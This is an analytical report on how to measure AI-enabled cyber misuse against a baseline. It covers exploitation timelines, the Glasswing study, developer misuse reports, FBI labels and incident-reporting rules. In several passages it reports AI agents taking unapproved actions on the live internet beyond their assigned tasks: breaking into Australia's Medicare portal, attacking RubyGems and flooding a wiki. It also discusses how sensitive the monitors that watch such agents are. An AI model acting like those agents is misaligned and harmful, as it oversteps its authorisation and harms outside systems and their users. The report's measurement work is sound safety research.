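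The public logs contain none of the confirmed successes. Cable and colleagues found no evidence that any of the three attempts in urlquery.net had succeeded, but they could not rule it out, since the agents may have used private scans or other routes. The Medicare break-in justifies their caution. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent first tried the Institute of Health and Welfare without success and then turned to Medicare, at about 4 or 5 am on 19 June. The attempt on the institute in urlquery.net's records came more than a day later, so those records alone would wrongly place the first attempt on the institute after the Medicare break-in.

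### What OpenAI's own logs could show

OpenAI could see much more than outsiders. Its records include the tasks it gave the agents, which model ran each one, and the models' written reasoning. It could also tell whether an attack had worked. But somebody still had to search those records, and the Australian case shows how long that took:

| Step | Date (Australian time) | Days after the break-in |
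|---|---|---|
| Agent breaks into the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI has documented the incident internally | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
| Services Australia's security staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| The prime minister's office learns of it | About 19 September | 92 |
| The government announces it | 24 September | 97 |

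EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* dates the break-in to 18 June, following Albanese. He was speaking in New York, where it was still the afternoon of 18 June when the break-in happened, so his date agrees with the Australian date of 19 June.

OpenAI took up to 54 of the 83 days before notification to find the incident, and at least 29 to tell the victim. The first delay is easier to excuse, because OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The second would seem strange to an outbreak investigator, since the 7-1-7 target for disease outbreaks allows one day between detection and notification. Albanese said it had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI sent its warning to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and the government took another nine days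 to pass it to his office.

It is unclear whether OpenAI had found the attack on RubyGems. The company had not told RubyGems that its agents were responsible when outsiders worked it out. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, points out that OpenAI either still could not identify the attack in its logs or knew about it and did not disclose it. The visits on 21 June suggest that OpenAI knew about the wiki activity within a day of it stopping. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, argues that OpenAI knew about this activity before the attack on Hugging Face and left the wiki out of what METR and Redwood could examine.

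OpenAI began publishing incidents under a new disclosure framework in September, starting with six (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It disclosed four more in October. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of them critical but took months to discover or disclose them. *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes.

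None of these disclosures includes a rate, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported one for an incident of its own. AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times and found that agents had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of the runs, or 8 percent. That figure applies only to that challenge and the models AISI tested, but another laboratory could repeat the challenge with a newer model and compare the results.

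OpenAI could do something similar for the start date by fixing a definition of a hacking attempt, applying it to runs from 2025 and early 2026, and publishing how many runs it searched and how many matched. If it found no matches in January's runs, and had tested the search on planted examples, the rule of three would give an upper limit on that month's rate. That would supply the lower end of the interval, which no public log can provide. Outside investigators would need access to runs from the same months to check the result.

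## Rates of software exploitation before and after new AI models

OpenAI can search its own logs, but outsiders usually have to compare all attacks before and after a model's release. If a new model helps people exploit software flaws, attackers should exploit more flaws after its release, or exploit them sooner. Public figures for both go back to 2018, well before ChatGPT, so there is a baseline. But many other things have changed since then, and it is hard to rule them out as causes of any difference.

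### Time from disclosure to exploitation

The most quoted measure is the time to exploit, the number of days between a flaw becoming public and the first known attack that uses it. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, publishes one series, and Zero Day Clock, a website created by Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig, publishes another.

| Year | Mandiant, mean days | Zero Day Clock, median days |
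|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 63 (2018–19) | 771 |
| 2019 | 63 (2018–19) | 485 |
| 2020 | 44 (2020 to early 2021) | 231 |
| 2021 | 32 (2021–22) | 68 |
| 2022 | 32 (2021–22) | 68 |
| 2023 | 5 | 5.3 |
| 2024 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 2025 | −7 | 0 |

Chaddha (2026) collected Mandiant's figures in *The Vulnerability Curve Bent With the AI Curve*, and ZeroDayClock's *Independent Reproducibility Guide* lists the other figures as of May 2026.

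The two series measure time to exploitation differently. Mandiant takes the mean for a sample of flaws (246 for 2021–22, according to SoS-VO's *Time-To-Exploit*). It counts from the release of the patch, so its latest result of −7 days means that attacks began an average of a week before the patch (Kutscher 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). Zero Day Clock takes the median for all flaws with confirmed exploitation and counts from the day the flaw appeared in the US National Vulnerability Database. The choice of starting date alone can shift a result by as much as those seven days. *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan 2020) found an average of nine days between disclosure and patch for 60 flaws from 2018 and 2019.

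The fall began before ChatGPT's release in 2022, so something other than AI started it, though AI may have sped up attacks later. Mandiant's mean had already halved by 2021–22, and Zero Day Clock's median had fallen by 91 percent by 2021. Rapid7 (2023), a security company, examined 50 prominent flaws and attacks from 2022 and reported that exploitation within the first week had risen 87 percent since 2020. Chaddha, whose company sells an AI security product, argues instead that the fall lines up with the arrival of ChatGPT and later models.

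### How record-keeping shortens the delay

Some of the early decline may come from how Zero Day Clock dates attacks. One of its sources is the date CISA added a flaw to its catalogue of exploited flaws, which opened only in November 2021. If a flaw was disclosed in mid-2018 and exploited within a week, its catalogue date would still show a delay of more than three years. For older flaws, the site fills gaps with dates from a collection of exploit code, which probably corrects some of these errors.

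If every attack on an older flaw were dated to November 2021, the measured delay between disclosure and attack would shrink by 365 days with each later year of disclosure, even if attackers' behaviour never changed. Between 2018 and 2021, the published median fell by 286, 254 and 163 days in successive years. Recording attacks later than they happened could therefore explain much of that fall.

The newest flaws have a different problem, because there has been no time for slow exploitation to show up. Suppose that attackers eventually exploit ten of the flaws disclosed each year, always with the same delays: 0, 0, 5, 20, 60, 200, 400, 700, 1,000 and 1,500 days. An analyst who includes only flaws that attackers are already known to have exploited would get these results:

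| Time since disclosure | Flaws counted | Median delay | Mean delay | Share exploited on day 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five years | 10 | 130 days | 389 days | 20% |
| One year | 6 | 12.5 days | 48 days | 33% |
| 90 days | 5 | 5 days | 17 days | 40% |

The median falls by 96 percent and the share exploited immediately doubles, although the attackers did nothing differently. Zero Day Clock's rules do not correct for this. In May 2026, the oldest flaws from 2025 had been public for only about 16 months, so none from that year could show a delay as long as the 771-day median for 2018. A fairer comparison would count only attacks within, say, 90 days of disclosure and leave out flaws that had been public for less than 90 days.

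Mandiant's figures may have the same bias. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* reports that in earlier years attackers first used at least a quarter of the exploited flaws more than six months after disclosure, while only two flaws from 2023 took that long. Flaws disclosed late in 2023 had much less time to be counted among those first exploited after six months.

The treatment of outliers matters even more. Mandiant's mean of 5 days for 2023 excludes 15 extreme cases. With them included, the mean is 47 days, as Chaddha acknowledges, which is higher than the 32 days for 2021–22. If the earlier means included their outliers, the apparent drop in 2023 becomes a rise. A few old flaws can greatly raise the mean of a small sample. A single nine-year delay adds 55 days to the mean of 60 flaws, and Metrick and colleagues found flaws that attackers first exploited in 2019, many years after the patch.

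Mandiant's mean also combines zero-days, which attackers exploit before a patch exists, with attacks that follow the patch. Suppose zero-day attacks start 20 days before the patch on average and the others start 40 days after it. If zero-days make up 60 percent of the sample, the mean is 4 days. If they make up 70 percent, it is −2 days, even though neither group has become faster. The zero-day share in Mandiant's data rose from 62 percent in 2021–22 to 70 percent in 2023. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* puts the 2023 count at 97 of 138 flaws.

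Looking only at attacks that followed a patch gives a much less dramatic picture:

| Flaws first exploited after a patch | 2018–19 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of flaws | about 25 | 41 |
| Exploited within a week | about 29% | 29% |
| Exploited within a month | about 64% | 56% |

The earlier percentages come from dividing Metrick and colleagues' figures by 42 percent, the share of flaws in their sample that attackers first exploited after a patch. The later percentages come from CPO Magazine. By these figures, attackers responded to patches no faster in 2023 than in 2018–19. CPO Magazine describes 2023 as faster than the years before it, which may be true of the years immediately before. The samples are small enough to hide a moderate change, and they don't cover the period after much better models arrived in 2025 and 2026.

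A series can also change without new data if the existing data is processed differently. The median for 2021 was 84 days in an earlier version of Zero Day Clock, quoted by the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, and 68 days in the May 2026 version. Both versions contain 3,515 pairs of flaws and exploits, so the difference probably comes from the rules for cleaning the data.

### Counts of flaws and zero-days

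Counting zero-days avoids much of the follow-up problem, because researchers often learn of an attack around when the flaw becomes public. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski et al., 2026) reports that Google tracked 78 zero-days in 2024 and 90 in 2025, down from a record 100 in 2023. Chaddha gives 106 for 2021, from an earlier Google review, but only 20 to 30 a year before that. The big increase therefore came before ChatGPT, and the count has not clearly risen since.

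Late discoveries have changed these counts only slightly so far. *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* (Stone and Sadowski, 2024) first reported 97 for that year, three fewer than the current figure. The count for 2024 was 75 when SecurityWeek's *Google Tracked 75 Zero-Days in 2024* appeared. But attackers are getting better at hiding, which Charrier and colleagues think may have reduced the number of browser attacks that researchers see. A steady count therefore does not prove that the number of attacks has stayed the same.

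The number of disclosed flaws has grown much faster, from 17,964 in 2018 to 49,458 in 2025. The steepest annual rise, 32 percent, came in 2024, and Chaddha connects it with AI coding. However, the Linux kernel's developers began issuing their own flaw identifiers that February. Flaws listed for Linux rose from 310 to 4,362, which accounts for about two-fifths of the year's increase. Chaddha notes this change but argues that the growth in severe flaws is still real.

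The number of exploited software flaws has grown roughly in line with the number disclosed. The broader of Chaddha's two exploitation catalogues lists 151 flaws from 2018 and 392 from 2025, an increase of 160 percent. The share of disclosed flaws that were exploited changed little, from 0.84 to 0.79 percent, though the 2025 share will probably rise as slower attacks are discovered.

### Project Glasswing

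A better comparison became possible in April 2026, when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a known group of companies on a known date. The model was far better than any public model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, twelve launch partners, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Anthropic itself, could use it to search their own and open-source software for flaws. IBM joined in May and about 150 unnamed organisations in June. Anthropic's terms barred companies controlled from China or Russia.

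*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) uses the launch of Mythos to study attacks and the disclosure of software flaws. It tests what happens when defenders get a powerful model first and disclose many more flaws, each of which could help an attacker who reads about it. The study does not measure attackers' use of Mythos, because they had no access to it.

Mosk used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that received something with the change over the same period in a group that did not. The second change estimates how the first group would have changed anyway.

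The 13 Glasswing firms disclosed an average of 29 flaws each per month before access and 116 afterwards, about four times as many. Over the same period, disclosures by Chinese firms rose by 23 percent, from a total of 157 a month to 193. If the Glasswing firms' disclosures would otherwise have grown at that rate, access multiplied them by about 3.96/1.23, or 3.2. Mosk's main estimate is lower, at 2.2, because it averages each firm's proportional change, while Microsoft and Google dominate the simple totals.

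The method assumes that both groups would have grown at the same rate without Glasswing. Mosk found no significant difference in their trends before the partners had access, and no effect in a test that used a false launch date of April 2025. Chinese law restricts how companies share information about flaws, but Mosk found no sign that disclosure practices had tightened around the launch.

The size of the effect is less certain. Disclosures by the Glasswing firms rose by only about 40 percent relative to 26 large firms outside China, and that comparison ends in May 2026 because some of the 26 may have joined Glasswing afterward. Anthropic had also released Claude Opus 4.6 in February. When Mosk estimated the two models' effects separately, the estimated effect of Mythos fell from a factor of 2.2 to 1.6, and there was a similar increase after the release of Opus 4.6. Some of that earlier increase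 may be due to Mythos, because the launch partners had early access to it in March.

The programme affected the comparison firms too. Independent researchers who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms. They also seem to have reported more in Chinese products. This would raise disclosures in the comparison groups and make Glasswing's effect look smaller than it was.

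The extra disclosures were mostly new discoveries. The number of flaws credited to the firms' own teams rose from about 4 per firm each month to 32, and the median time between reserving an identifier for a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22. The number of high-impact flaws rose about two and a half times. Software makers fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, but Anthropic's partners had found thousands more that they had not yet disclosed.

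### Attacks on the Glasswing firms

Mosk then asked whether attackers had used the additional flaws:

| Outcome for Glasswing firms | Change relative to Chinese firms | Change relative to large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Share exploited within one month | Down 0.92 points, from 1.42% | No clear change |
| Share exploited within three months | No clear change | Down 1.24 points, from 1.89% |
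| Share already exploited at disclosure | Down 0.85 points, from 1.20% | Down 0.87 points, from 1.42% |
| Number exploited within three months | Not estimated | No clear change |

The shares can fall even if the number of attacks does not. If attackers exploit two of 100 disclosed flaws, and defenders then find another 100 that nobody is attacking, the share falls from 2 to 1 percent although attackers still exploit two flaws. The share of zero-days falls almost automatically, because many zero-days are discovered only when somebody notices an attack, while a model searching code mostly finds flaws that nobody has used. Mosk accepts this explanation and treats even the fall in the shares as no more than suggestive, because only 13 firms had access.

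The number of exploited flaws would show whether attacks had changed, but it is too small for a precise answer. Mosk gives an average of about 0.23 flaws per firm per month that were exploited within three months, or roughly one per firm every four months. That average appears to include the comparison firms, because the Glasswing firms' total is 6.5 a month, or 0.5 each.

Even with the higher figure, the expected number of exploited flaws from April and May, the two post-launch months in this comparison, is only about 13. If the true rate had not changed, the count would fall between 7 and 20 about 95 percent of the time. Attackers could therefore have exploited 50 percent more flaws than expected without leaving clear evidence of an increase.

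Mosk's full calculation has a similar margin, with a 95 percent interval from a 68 percent fall to a 38 percent rise in the number of vulnerabilities exploited within three months. This interval supports Mosk's conclusion that the counts rule out a doubling of attacks, but the one-month interval does not, because it extends to a rise of 164 percent.

Mosk points out another weakness, which is that the dates record when exploitation became public, not when it began. Symantec's old download records showed that zero-day attacks can stay hidden for months, so some flaws that seem unexploited today may have been exploited before the launch. The delay also differs between groups. For flaws published before the launch, the median time from disclosure to the first evidence of an attack was 175 days for Chinese products, while for Glasswing products the evidence typically appeared on the day of disclosure.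 In the main study window, only eight flaws in Chinese products had known attacks within three months, compared with 59 at the Glasswing firms.

Some Glasswing firms also detect attacks, and access to Mythos could have raised their counts by improving that detection. Mosk repeated the analysis using only CISA's catalogue, which depends less on any one company's reports, and found the same pattern.

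Public exploit code is more common than known attacks and therefore easier to measure. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder et al., 2020) found that 4.1 percent of disclosed flaws had public exploit code within a year, which provides a baseline from before capable AI. In Mosk's data, about 4.5 percent of flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026 had public exploit code. The studies used different collections of exploits and followed the flaws for different lengths of time, so the small difference means little. But the similarity is surprising if exploits now cost only a few dollars each to write with AI, as Chaddha reports. People may be writing exploits with AI and keeping them private, or cost may not have been what held them back.

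After the Glasswing launch, the share of the firms' flaws with public exploit code did not change relative to that of the large non-Chinese firms. Because the firms disclosed more flaws, the number with exploit code rose by about two-thirds. The number of known attacks did not rise comparably, which suggests that attackers use new exploits selectively.

### Modelling a world without AI

Researchers who have no comparison group can try to model the baseline. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* does this for nine types of cyberattack. It estimates the expected annual damage from each type by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a successful attack. The baseline values, which assume attackers don't use AI, are based on threat reports, past cases and expert review. The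 paper then estimates how much AI would change each value, and finds that the best systems available at the time increased the risk from seven of the nine types of attack.

The model uses recent statistics on the assumption that AI had not yet affected them. The researchers defend this assumption by citing GPT-4o's low score on hacking exercises, and Kutscher's account of Mandiant's work in 2025 gives it some support. After more than 500,000 hours of investigations, Mandiant did not regard 2025 as the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, and it traced most successful intrusions to ordinary human and organisational failures.

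The assumption is much weaker for fraud. A model can fail a hacking exercise and still write a convincing email, and models wrote at least half of the spam in Barracuda's collection by April 2025. The paper's introduction cites Hao and colleagues as an example of AI meaningfully helping attackers that year. Even for hacking, one test score is a narrow measure of usefulness. Resilient Cyber describes research in which GPT-4, released in 2023, exploited 87 percent of the known flaws in a test. This result makes it harder to assume that criminals could not do the same, though it does not show that they did.

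Small errors in the four baseline values multiply. If AI had already raised each value by 5 percent, the supposed baseline would be 1.05⁴, or about 1.22, times the true one. If later AI made the risk 50 percent higher than it would be without any AI, the model would show an increase of only about 23 percent (1.50/1.22 ≈ 1.23).

Using statistics from before 2022 would avoid this problem but create another, because crime has changed in other ways. Kutscher reports that the median time between one criminal group breaking into a network and handing it over to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher attributes this to closer cooperation, with the first group now often installing the second group's malware during the initial break-in, though the change could be mistaken for the work of AI agents. Analysts using a model with a 2021 baseline could wrongly attribute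 any extra damage from this cooperation to AI. Running the model with both old and recent statistics would at least show how much the choice of baseline affects the results.

### What totals can show about AI

A steady number of attacks is weak evidence of how many attackers use AI, because the total reflects the net effect of everything that changed. As with spam, criminals can hand their work over to AI without changing the total. The total could also stay the same if AI helped attackers find more flaws and helped defenders remove just as many.

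Google's count of 90 zero-days in 2025 makes it unlikely that AI had multiplied detected zero-day attacks several times over by then, unless other kinds of zero-day attack had fallen sharply. The count doesn't rule out an increase of 20 or 30 percent, which would be well within normal year-to-year variation. It also doesn't cover 2026, when Google first identified a zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI.

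A rise in the total is harder to interpret, because more software, better detection or a change in reporting rules could also cause it. Comparing groups of firms, as Mosk did, removes changes that affect both groups equally. At the old rate, the Glasswing firms would have about 78 exploited flaws after a full year, enough to detect a change of about a quarter if the comparison were otherwise perfect. But by then, many of the large non-Chinese firms may have had access for most of the year, which would make them less useful for comparison. The Chinese firms would remain a separate group, but attacks on their products often take months to become known.

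## What AI misuse monitoring does not measure

Public records of exploited flaws can show whether attacks have increased, but not whether attackers used AI. The companies that run the models can often see this directly, and several publish reports on misuse. These reports describe individual attackers in detail but rarely include the information needed for a baseline: how many cases the company examined, what share of attacks its monitors miss, and whether its counting method stayed the same throughout.

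### What AI developers report

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, ranging from Russian espionage to fake dating apps. Anthropic describes them as its "most notable and novel" cases rather than as typical misuse. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company gets its leads from detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources. A partner's tip can expose an attacker the tools missed, but a count of cases that includes tips depends partly on how many tips partners send.

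In the same report, Anthropic writes that it found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, and that Mythos has safeguards that greatly limit harmful use. It does not say how many conversations it searched or what share of attacks its monitors would have caught. Restricted access may also help explain the result, because Mythos Preview went first to selected companies, which were unlikely to include criminals.

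Suppose Anthropic had screened every conversation with these models. It could then miss an attack only if the detector failed. If there were N attacks and the detector had sensitivity s, the chance of missing all of them would be (1 − s)^N. Setting this to 5 percent gives the largest number of attacks that is still plausible after a count of zero:

N = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − s)

With a sensitivity of 60 percent, there could still have been up to three attacks. At 10 percent there could have been up to 28, and at 1 percent nearly 300. These limits assume that the detector misses each attack independently, which would be wrong if one group ran 50 operations using the same disguise.

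Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) comes closer to showing a trend. It analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and gave each a risk score from 0 to 100. The share with at least a medium score rose from 33 percent in the first half of the period to 56 percent in the second.

The 832 accounts are only some of those that Anthropic banned. Guru and colleagues chose the ones with enough detail to classify the attackers' techniques, and this choice could affect the trend. Suppose investigators documented 200 low-risk and 100 higher-risk accounts in the first half. If software then took over the simpler bans and investigators documented only 80 low-risk accounts in the second half, the higher-risk share would rise from 33 to 56 percent even if the number of higher-risk accounts stayed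 at 100. The post also states that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but its evidence is about shares.

The scoring could have changed too. Anthropic's safety classifiers supply part of each score, and Claude grades the attacker's technical skill. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

Other evidence suggests that at least some of the change is real. Attackers asked for more help finding accounts inside a network and with automated data theft, and less help building tools. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves, so investigators probably did not just record later cases in more detail. Anthropic has since updated its classifiers again, which will make next year's figures harder to compare.

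### Google's 12,000 attempts

The largest published number comes from Google DeepMind, where Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 12,000 instances of attackers trying to use AI (*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*). They used these instances to select seven typical kinds of attack and to decide which stages to test models on, so they did not need a rate. But a reader could easily mistake the number for a count of AI-enabled attacks.

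It is unclear what counts as one instance. The paper's abstract refers to "AI involvement in cyber incidents," while its main text refers to attempts to use AI. Some of the examples are minor, such as asking about character-encoding problems in a file-sharing program. If each question counts separately, one hacker who asks many questions could account for hundreds of instances.

A more serious limitation is that the paper's data on AI misuse came from the Gemini activity of known state-linked groups from more than 20 countries. This data cannot reveal an attacker nobody has identified, however much that attacker uses Gemini, and it leaves out groups that use only other companies' models.

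Google could still use these records, if they are dated, to set a useful baseline for the next Gemini model. For a fixed list of groups, it could publish how many used Gemini for an attack each month and how many it was able to observe. The baseline would cover only those groups. OpenAI's 2026 disclosures list incidents of misbehaviour by its own agents but not how many runs it searched. Publishing both could give a similar baseline for those agents.

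### Monitors for agents that act on their own

Developers also monitor their own AI agents for harmful actions that nobody requested. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report treats this risk separately from those of automated AI research and of chemical and biological weapons, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026).

METR published a review of the misalignment section on 20 October 2026. It thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did. Outsiders with only the public version would therefore have overestimated how much an absence of detected incidents proves.

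METR plans to measure sensitivity. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes work on testing how well automated monitors perform and a plan to track models' unintended behaviour over time. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It covered a single month, and repeating it with the same tests would start a time series.

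A more basic problem for researchers outside these companies is the shortage of known cases to test their methods on. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts about detecting AI systems that operate outside human control, and identified 12 kinds of trace such systems might leave. They say nobody has validated the approach on real incidents "because none have been confirmed."

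By the paper's date, 23 June 2026, OpenAI's agents had already attacked RubyGems, filled a German wiki with posts and broken into Australia's Medicare portal, but the public did not know that AI agents were responsible. Whether these events count as a loss of control depends on the definition, since the agents were working on tasks OpenAI had set, but they are at least the kind of unapproved outside activity that the proposed methods should catch. The absence of confirmed cases in June was therefore weak evidence that nothing had happened.

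Bollinger and colleagues rate continuous activity at an inhuman pace as a low-value trace because it is easy to imitate, but it would have flagged the sudden flood of posts on the nearly disused wiki. Researchers could now test all 12 traces against each known incident, and against ordinary automated traffic from the same sites to measure false positives.

### CrowdStrike's 89 percent

Security companies see attacks from the victims' side and tend to publish growth rates. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) gives one of the most quoted, an 89 percent increase between 2024 and 2025 in "attacks by AI-enabled adversaries". This figure counts all attacks by groups that use AI, including any in which they did not use it.

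The distinction soon disappeared. The subheading of the press release, CrowdStrike (2026), says that "AI-enabled attacks surge 89%". Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly in the Last Year, Warns CrowdStrike* then reported that the number of AI-enabled attacks had nearly doubled. The press release also says that attackers exploited 42 percent of vulnerabilities before disclosure, whereas the report gives a 42 percent increase in the number of zero-days. (Google's count of zero-days rose by only 15 percent in the same year.)

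A count of attacks by groups known to use AI can rise even when the total number of attacks does not. Suppose ten groups each carry out 20 attacks a year. If a security company has seen four of them use AI by 2024 and eight by 2025, its count of attacks by AI-using groups doubles from 80 to 160, although the total stays at 200.

CrowdStrike says that most of the groups that adopted AI increased their attacks, so relabelling probably does not explain the whole rise. But following a fixed list of groups creates another bias if the list comes from the later year. Analysts have more chances to catch a group using AI if it attacks often, so groups that were unusually active in 2025 are more likely to be on the list. Those groups will tend to have attacked more in 2025 than in 2024 whether or not AI helped them.

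One or two groups could also account for much of the increase. CrowdStrike names the North Korean group Famous Chollima as a user of AI and reports that its activity doubled. A fairer test would select the groups that analysts already knew were using AI at the end of 2024, and compare the growth in their activity with that of groups not known to use AI.

CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) has a newer figure with a similar weakness. Detection leads triggered by AI agents grew 2.5 times as fast as those triggered by people. For example, if leads triggered by people rose by 20 percent, those triggered by agents rose by 50 percent, which could mean from 10 to 15 or from 10,000 to 15,000. A lead is also only a reason to investigate, and companies' own agents could trigger many leads.

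### What the FBI's AI label counts

The FBI's AI statistics have no earlier years for comparison. In a three-year table of complaints from people aged 60 and over, its annual report marks the AI category as not captured in 2023 or 2024.

A complaint gets the "AI Related" label if it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", whether or not the criminal used AI. A complaint about a fake investment fund that promised profits from an AI trading robot could qualify, even if people wrote every message to the victim. This might matter a great deal, because investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the $893 million in AI-related losses.

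The label must also miss many cases in which criminals used AI. The FBI received 24,768 complaints of business email compromise in 2025, and its breakdown lists 135 of them, about 0.5 percent, as AI-related. Hao and colleagues estimated that AI models wrote at least 14 percent of the emails used in this type of fraud in April 2025. If the same share applied to the complaints, AI would have written emails in nearly 3,500 cases, and the FBI's label would have caught about 4 percent of them.

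That comparison is rough because one figure describes emails that a security company intercepted and the other describes frauds that victims reported. The FBI's breakdown by crime type also covers only 13,496 of the 22,364 AI-related complaints. If the remaining complaints were divided among crime types in the same proportions, the label's sensitivity would still be below 7 percent. The low figure is not surprising, since the FBI says many victims of investment fraud don't realise how much AI may have been involved.

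A shift in public awareness could therefore change the official count a lot. If the true number of AI-assisted frauds stayed the same but the share of victims who mentioned AI rose from 4 to 8 percent, the count would double.

The FBI could still produce earlier figures. The label depends on the text of a complaint, so staff could apply the same rule to stored complaints from 2018 to 2024. Old complaints about AI trading robots would show how often the label applies when the criminals could not have used a modern model. The FBI already has a similar label for cryptocurrency, with figures going back to 2017.

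### What incident-reporting rules ask for

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) reviews several reporting duties in the European Union's AI Act as they apply to AI agents. From 2 August 2026, Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. But the EU has deferred the main requirements for those systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

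The Act also requires providers and users of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that logs could expire before anyone notices a compromise that an attacker built up slowly. The zero-day attacks that Bilge and Dumitras found had lasted an average of 312 days before disclosure, so a company that deleted its logs after six months would often have lost the records of an attack's beginning. The Act does not specify that logs must record an agent's use of tools, its changes to its own memory or its handing of work to other agents, which are the details most likely to show what the agent did.

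California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days of discovery. The law sets a high threshold, covering events such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, so ordinary fraud and most break-ins would not qualify.

Neither law would produce a rate by itself. A regulator that receives three reports in a year doesn't know whether they came from a thousand agents or ten million, or whether companies that reported nothing had looked. Disease programmes often deal with the second problem through zero reporting, in which clinics send a form every week even if they saw no cases. AI regulators could require a similar regular form stating how many agent runs a company had and how many it checked.

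Public incident databases are even less suited to measuring how often misuse occurs, because they depend largely on what journalists notice. The OECD's monitor gave two wrong dates for the wiki incident and entered it twice. These databases are useful for finding known cases to test a detector on, but their yearly totals also reflect how much the press writes about AI.

### Which baselines exist and which can still be built

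The position varies a great deal between attack channels:

| Attack channel | Existing before-number | Can archives supply one? | Most useful missing measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud email | Yes, from February to November 2022 | Yes, and for earlier years if companies kept the mail | Total volume in a fixed set of mailboxes |
| Voice and video impersonation | No | Only in part, from old complaints and any recorded calls | An AI field on fraud forms that also asks for the evidence |
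| AI-written malware | No reliable one | Yes, from dated malware collections | False-positive rate for each year before 2020 |
| Break-ins run by agents | Decoy counts since late 2024, but none before capable agents existed | In part, from stored decoy sessions and developers' logs | Detection rate for known agents sent to the decoys |
| Indirect prompt injection | A true zero before AI systems read web pages, but no measured early series | Yes for public web pages, and perhaps for email | The same search of one web snapshot a year |
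| Zero-days found with AI | For all zero-days, but not for the AI share | Mostly no, unless developers kept old conversations | A search of those conversations whenever a zero-day becomes public |
| Influence campaigns | No established AI share | Yes, if platforms kept the posts they removed | Detector results on campaigns from before 2020 |
| AI-assisted biological misuse | Very few attacks of any kind, and no public rate of attempts to get AI help | Only from developers' stored conversations | A published zero with its denominator and sensitivity |

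Voice cloning is probably the hardest common crime to establish a baseline for. Emails from 2019 can still be examined, but few people recorded phone calls from impostors. Old complaints can show how often victims suspected a fake voice, but not how often one was used, and their suspicion depended on whether they had heard of such fakes.

Zero-days could become easier to study. A finished exploit rarely shows whether a person or a model found the flaw, but once the flaw is public, an AI developer could search old conversations for the affected software and code, much as Bilge and Dumitras searched old download records. A match would still need review, since the user might have been a legitimate researcher. The search would cover only the conversations the developer had kept from its own models.

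Biological attacks are so rare that even if the risk rose tenfold, years could pass without one, so a count of completed attacks is almost useless as a warning. Attempts to get help from a model are more common and can be counted earlier, but students and scientists ask many of the same questions. Developers would need to set a fixed line between research and misuse before comparing one year with another.

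### Five measurements that would fill the gaps

For most of the channels in the table, the most urgent need is raw data, because nobody can recreate it later. Companies should keep samples of emails, commands, network traffic and model conversations in their original form, including those that looked harmless, as Symantec did with its download reports.

Analysts also need a detector that stays the same. Developers will rightly keep improving the detector they use to stop attacks, but they can save a dated copy and run it on a sample each month. The frozen copy will miss more attacks as attackers change their methods, so a flat count doesn't prove that the number of attacks is flat. Running the newest detector on old data partly corrects for this.

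Planted test attacks, repeated after each major model release, measure what the detector misses. The tests should imitate real methods, such as the espionage group's splitting of a break-in into innocent-looking requests, and the monitoring team should not know when they will happen.

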